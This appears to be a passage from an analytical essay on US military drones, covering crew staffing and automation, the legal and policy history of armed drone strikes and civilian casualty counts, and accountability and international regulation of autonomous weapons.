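The number of pilots and sensor operators falls by about 80 percent, from 104 to 20, but the total number of people falls by only 19 percent. Biegalski could therefore be right about pilots even if the Air Force as a whole saved few people. If commanders responded by asking for five orbits instead of four, the extra orbit would use up the entire saving.

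The real saving might be smaller. One crew could struggle if two of its aircraft needed to attack at the same time. If a second crew were kept on duty for such moments, sharing crews would by itself save 40 people instead of 60. Squadrons also seldom had the full ten crews per orbit, so some of the people released would fill existing gaps.

None of these figures include the intelligence analysts who watch the video. Four aircraft produce the same amount of video whether one crew flies them or four do, so the analysts would have less work only if software did some of the watching. Maintenance work might also shrink if software became better at predicting which parts were about to fail. Harrison thinks this would be a more useful way to apply artificial intelligence in the near term than improving how weapons operate.

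### The Army's automatic landings

The Army used more automation than the Air Force and required less pilot training. Its Gray Eagle takes off and lands automatically, and its operators direct it by pointing and clicking. Enlisted soldiers fly the aircraft and operate its sensors. The Air Force used officers as pilots and enlisted airmen as sensor operators, and its Predator and Reaper pilots flew by "stick and rudder" (Scharre, 2015, *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*).

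The Air Force defended its approach by arguing that its missions were harder. Army drones tended to support troops in one area, while Air Force drones covered wider regions and sometimes crossed airspace without air traffic control. That is a reasonable argument for giving pilots more training, but not for having them land the aircraft by hand.

In a law for fiscal year 2017, Congress sided with the Army's approach and told the Air Force to use significant numbers of enlisted drone pilots. The Air Force opened only the unarmed Global Hawk to them, although most of its vacancies were on the Reaper. War Room adds that Global Hawk units already had more officer pilots than they needed. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, the Air Force's former intelligence chief, objected that more candidates would not help because the shortage was of instructors. Staffing at the main Reaper school supports his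 claim. In September 2019 the school had filled 75 percent of its pilot instructor posts and 58 percent of its sensor instructor posts. GAO also found shortfalls in the training of the Army's own drone pilots.

Harrison's comparison covers staffing, not accidents, so it does not show which service's method was safer. Crashes per flying hour would be a misleading measure of landing safety, because an Air Force drone might stay up for 16 hours or more, and an aircraft on shorter flights would land more often in the same number of hours. A fair comparison would count accidents per landing and allow for differences in weather, airfields and aircraft.

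The Reaper gained automatic landing gradually. In early 2021 Harrison wrote that the Air Force had been slower than the Army to embrace it. By 2024 test crews had combined automatic take-off and landing with satellite control, so they no longer needed pilots at the airfield. In the Mitchell Institute podcast *Ready to Fight All Night*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, a Reaper pilot who helped to develop the method, said that Reapers had flown between Pacific islands with four to six maintainers and about a pallet and a half of equipment at each stop. Normally 59 people work at the airfield for one orbit, but they have to keep four aircraft flying around the clock, while the small teams only service visiting aircraft.

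### Who will run the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Jensen went on to lead the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit for the CCA. In 2024 the make-up of a CCA squadron was still undecided. Jensen said the questions the unit had to settle included "Do we need pilots?"

The CCA is unlikely to reduce the number of fighter pilots soon because it is meant to fly alongside them, as the Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) argues. It could still do without its own remote crew if software flew it and a fighter pilot directed it. Maintenance looks harder to cut. Lieutenant Colonel Gary Glojek, a fighter pilot, said on the same podcast that he wanted specialist teams, modelled on motor-racing pit crews, to refuel and rearm the aircraft quickly between flights.

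How often the CCA flies in peacetime may matter more to its staffing than how autonomous it is. Drones failed to reduce the workforce largely because commanders wanted them in the air every day. CSIS suggests that aircraft with less everyday work could stay in storage while crews trained in simulators, and that part-time reserve units could run some of them. This might suit the CCA, because the Air Force wants it mainly for a major war. But the CCA will need to fly in exercises with crewed fighters, and commanders may find everyday uses for it, as they did for the Predator.

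The future of today's drone crews is just as unsettled. In 2022 Jackson complained that the Air Force had no plan for its more than 2,000 drone pilots once the Reaper retired, and wanted a shorter course to move them into crewed aircraft. The Mitchell Institute had argued for keeping the crews together because their experience would help with more autonomous aircraft. It warned that many experienced people had left when the Air Force abruptly gave up the MC-12, a small crewed surveillance plane, in 2015.

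Jackson assumed that the Air Force would skip another remotely piloted aircraft and go straight to autonomous ones. That is less certain now that the service is seeking a successor to the Reaper. The new aircraft could give the crews work, but the number of crews needed will depend on how much of the flying its software does.

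## Whether law restrained armed drones or followed their use

People who disagree about how to regulate autonomous weapons often cite the same history of armed drones. Some think it shows that legal restraints weaken once a weapon proves useful. Others think the existing law of war can cover a new weapon if governments work out detailed rules while engineers develop it.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, gave a much-cited warning about autonomous weapons in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). Governments that could build these weapons had said they did not plan to use them. Heyns replied that armed forces had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and that "initial intentions are often cast aside" when a technology offers an advantage.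 He expected states to want autonomous weapons for targeted killing, which is the deliberate killing of a particular person who was chosen in advance and is not in custody. He called on every state to pause work on autonomous weapons.

Heyns wrote that governments had ruled out using aeroplanes and drones to attack, but his claim about drones is doubtful. The only source he gave is a web page about First World War fighters. The Air Force had test-fired a missile from a drone as early as 1971, and it seems to have had no policy against arming the Predator.

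In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that armed forces create norms, or standards of appropriate behaviour, by developing, testing and using weapons, often before any public debate. They say a procedure adopted for its efficiency can come to seem legitimate. Their main precedent is the American drone programme, which they argue made drone strikes normal and so harder to challenge. They accept that the programme did not create customary international law, which requires widespread practice by states that believe the law requires or permits it.

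In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman agree that prohibitions often erode. Early bans on submarine and air warfare gave way to rules on how to use submarines and aircraft, although the ban on poison gas largely held. Anderson and Waxman oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because such weapons might eventually harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. They want governments to review each weapon as it develops, publish their standards and gradually agree on common ones.

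### Obstacles before September 2001

Legal objections delayed the armed Predator several times. In September 2000 Air Force lawyers barred engineers from working on the aircraft until Congress gave permission to arm it, which stopped work for ten days. On 17 October officials halted it again, according to Grissom and colleagues, because an armed Predator might violate the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles of certain ranges. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, which also describes a Predator. Unlike a cruise missile, however, a Predator carries a separate weapon and returns to base. In December a panel from several government departments decided that the treaty allowed armed Predators.

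White House officials also worried about the political consequences of flying an armed drone from a ground station in Germany. Engineers responded by moving the crew to the United States and continued the project, beginning final tests of the new arrangement on 10 September 2001.

The hardest question was who would authorize a killing. The CIA feared violating a presidential ban on assassination in place since 1976, and the Pentagon was uneasy about attacking an individual outside a combat zone. President Bush's senior advisers discussed the question on 4 September 2001 but did not settle it, and they postponed any armed strike on Osama bin Laden until they did.

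Within about a week of the 11 September attacks, Bush secretly authorized the CIA to kill or capture members of al-Qaeda, and Congress authorized force against those responsible. Vincent observes that American leaders began routinely taking positions that had been unthinkable on 10 September. As recently as July, the US ambassador to Israel had publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings.

Anderson and Waxman's account fits the questions about the weapon itself, which lawyers settled within months. It fits the question about killing less well, because the September 11 attacks ended that dispute before lawyers had settled it. But the attacks also count against the idea that a weapon's usefulness erodes restraint in using it, because the restraint gave way before the Predator had killed anyone.

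### The case for killing outside war zones

The Air Force and the CIA used the same aircraft in different settings. The Air Force flew them mainly in Afghanistan, Iraq and later Syria, where the United States was openly fighting and crews followed military rules of engagement. The CIA ran a covert campaign in Pakistan, and both the CIA and military special operations forces carried out strikes in Yemen. Air Force personnel reportedly flew many of the CIA's aircraft, but the agency controlled those missions. Most of the legal controversy concerned strikes outside recognized war zones.

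American officials justified drone strikes partly as self-defence. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an armed attack, and the United States argued that this right extended to al-Qaeda members in any country that was "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. Some governments, including Yemen's, also consented to the strikes. Pakistan's protested in public but at times cooperated in private.

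Officials also argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda itself. The law of war lets soldiers kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, but outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only as a last resort to protect life. In 2006 the US Supreme Court applied a basic rule for wars with non-state groups to the conflict with al-Qaeda, but it did not decide how far that conflict extended. Critics replied that an armed conflict does not extend to every country a fighter enters. Heyns feared that governments would come to treat the whole world as a permanent battlefield.

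Self-defence against a future attack normally requires that the attack be imminent. A Justice Department paper from 2011, which NBC News published in 2013, argued that officials could treat a senior al-Qaeda leader who was continually planning attacks as an imminent threat, even without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Its reason was that waiting might mean losing the only chance to stop him. The reasoning is understandable, but it makes "imminent" depend more on a person's role than on when an attack is coming. It also illustrates a point in Bode and Huelss's later book, as summarized in Air University Press' *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, that practice is likely to fill the gap where international law is indeterminate.

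The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, who had joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, raised a further problem because he was an American citizen. The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life without due process of law. The Obama administration argued that a careful review by senior officials could satisfy this requirement without a court, at least when capture was not feasible. A CIA drone killed Awlaki on 30 September 2011. Two weeks later a military strike killed his 16-year-old son, also a citizen, whom officials said they had not targeted.

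### What the courts decided

Awlaki's father had sued in 2010 to stop the government from killing his son. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the father lacked standing and that the Constitution left such decisions to the president and Congress. After the killings, the family sued again for damages. In 2014 another judge rejected the government's claim that courts had no role and found that the family had made a plausible due-process claim over Anwar al-Awlaki's death. She still dismissed the case because no law allowed the family to sue officials personally for such a killing.

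In 2017 a federal appeals court also ruled against Yemenis who had lost relatives in a 2012 strike, holding that judges should not second-guess decisions to carry out such strikes. One of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed that precedent required this result but complained that Congress was not supervising the strikes properly either.

Other Yemenis sued in Germany, because signals for American drones pass through the US air base at Ramstein. In July 2025 Germany's constitutional court accepted that the state could have a duty to protect foreigners abroad from serious breaches of international law. But it found too little evidence of systematic violations to require Germany to act.

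The American cases therefore did not settle whether the strikes were lawful, and officials could continue as if they were. The courts had more effect on secrecy. In 2014 an appeals court ordered the government to release much of its legal memorandum on killing Awlaki.

### Presidential rules

In May 2013 President Obama approved guidance for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. These requirements were stricter than the law of war, which allows some civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage. But the guidance was a policy that any president could change, and it did not cover the main war zones where the Air Force flew.

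President Trump replaced it in 2017. His rules no longer required the target to be an imminent threat and gave commanders more freedom to act without White House approval. President Biden restored closer White House control in 2021 and issued new rules in 2022 that generally required him to approve adding a person to the target list. In February 2025, after Trump returned to office, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had relaxed those limits.

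That September the US military began killing people on boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, reportedly using Reapers among other aircraft. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Congress had not authorized such a conflict, and many lawyers denied that one existed. The strikes continued into 2026.

Bode and Huelss predicted in 2018 that it would be hard to return to the situation before the drone programme. So far they have been right, because no president has given up the claimed power to kill suspected enemies outside conventional battlefields, and one has extended it to a new kind of target. But the rules tightened under Obama and Biden and loosened under Trump, rather than only loosening as drones became familiar. The aircraft changed fairly little over that time, so the choice of president seems to have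 affected the rules more than the weapon's capabilities did.

The record also raises a problem for Anderson and Waxman. They urged the government to resist secrecy because other countries cannot adopt standards they have not seen. Yet in 2013 the Obama administration published only a summary of its guidance. It released the document itself in 2016, after a lawsuit, with parts blacked out.

### Counting civilian deaths

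In July 2016 the US government published its first overall count of deaths from strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It reported that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, estimated between 380 and 801 civilian deaths over the same years, so even its lowest figure was more than three times the government's highest.

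Government and outside counts of civilian deaths both have weaknesses. The government had surveillance video and secret intelligence, but it seldom sent investigators to the site. Outside groups relied on local reporters, witnesses and unnamed officials, and armed groups sometimes controlled the area. The two sides could also disagree about who was a civilian. In 2012 the New York Times reported that officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless evidence later cleared him. The government denied this in 2016. The official figures do not separate CIA strikes from military ones, so they cannot show whether one organization was more careful than the other.

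In 2019 Trump cancelled an Obama order that required annual counts of civilian deaths. A separate law still required the Pentagon to report civilian deaths from its own operations, so the main effect was to hide the CIA's counts.

### Who answers for an autonomous attack

The people responsible for a Reaper strike, the crew and the commander who gave permission, are usually easy to identify, at least within the military, and recorded video shows much of what they saw. In a May 2013 statement that Lawfare reproduced, Heyns said that drones "still have a 'human in the loop'", while an autonomous weapon's computer would decide whom to attack.

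If an autonomous aircraft mistook a bus for a military truck and destroyed it, the aircraft could not have committed a crime, because it has no intentions. The programmers may have worked on separate parts of the software years earlier, and none of them would have meant to hit a bus. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that subordinates would commit a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns doubted that this doctrine would work if the commander could not understand the software well enough to predict what it would do. He argued that using the weapon should be illegal if nobody could be held responsible.

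The usual reply is that the commander who sends out a weapon is still responsible for that decision. A commander who used an autonomous aircraft over a crowded city, knowing it could not tell buses from trucks, would be at fault for launching the attack, whatever the software then did. Anderson and Waxman add that prosecuting individuals is only one way to enforce the law of war. They would rely more on state responsibility, exercised through weapons reviews, planning and rules of engagement. They think it would be wrong to give up a weapon that saved lives just to ensure that someone could always be blamed.

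The reply works well for recklessness but poorly for errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But human crews make honest mistakes too. On 29 August 2021 a Reaper strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after its operators mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. An Air Force investigation found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody, although it knew who had made the decision. That knowledge did allow investigators to reconstruct what had gone wrong.

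Autonomy could therefore widen the existing gap if more deaths looked like accidents. Some of the remedies Heyns suggested would help, such as naming the responsible person before each use, recording what the weapon did and reviewing the footage after every lethal attack. Recordings would be less useful if nobody could explain why the software chose its target.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

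Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Some categories are exempt, including certain systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles under human supervision. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, generally do not need this approval. The Deputy Defense Secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

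The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons set up a procedure for approving them, so Heyns was generous to praise it as a kind of moratorium. The directive is also only a departmental policy, which the Pentagon could rewrite as easily as presidents rewrote the rules for drone strikes.

Much will depend on what the CCA's supervising pilot does in practice. Anderson and Waxman warn that a system its designers consider automated may in effect be autonomous if the operator has too little time or information to intervene. A fighter pilot who directs several of these jets during a battle might approve their targets almost without checking them. The 2023 revision does guard against the risk that a software update could change a weapon's behavior unnoticed. It requires new testing after changes to how a system operates, including those that come from machine learning.

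### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), a Red Cross statement of 18 November, called on states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that three days later a conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules but not to negotiate a binding ban.

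More than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons going into the UN talks in Geneva. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russian objections blocked a mandate for a binding treaty. The delegates settled for asking states to draw up, by consensus, an "instrument" that may have no legal force. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny reported that the United States and Russia were both seeking to block binding rules.

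The same convention has restrained a weapon before it was widely used. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Pentagon lawyers rejected such weapons in the same decade. But blinding lasers were easy to define, and armed forces could manage without them. Autonomy is harder to define because it can be introduced through many small software changes, and several major powers already want it.

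Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could then block it. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and Anderson and Waxman expect the states most likely to build autonomous weapons to stay out of this one too.
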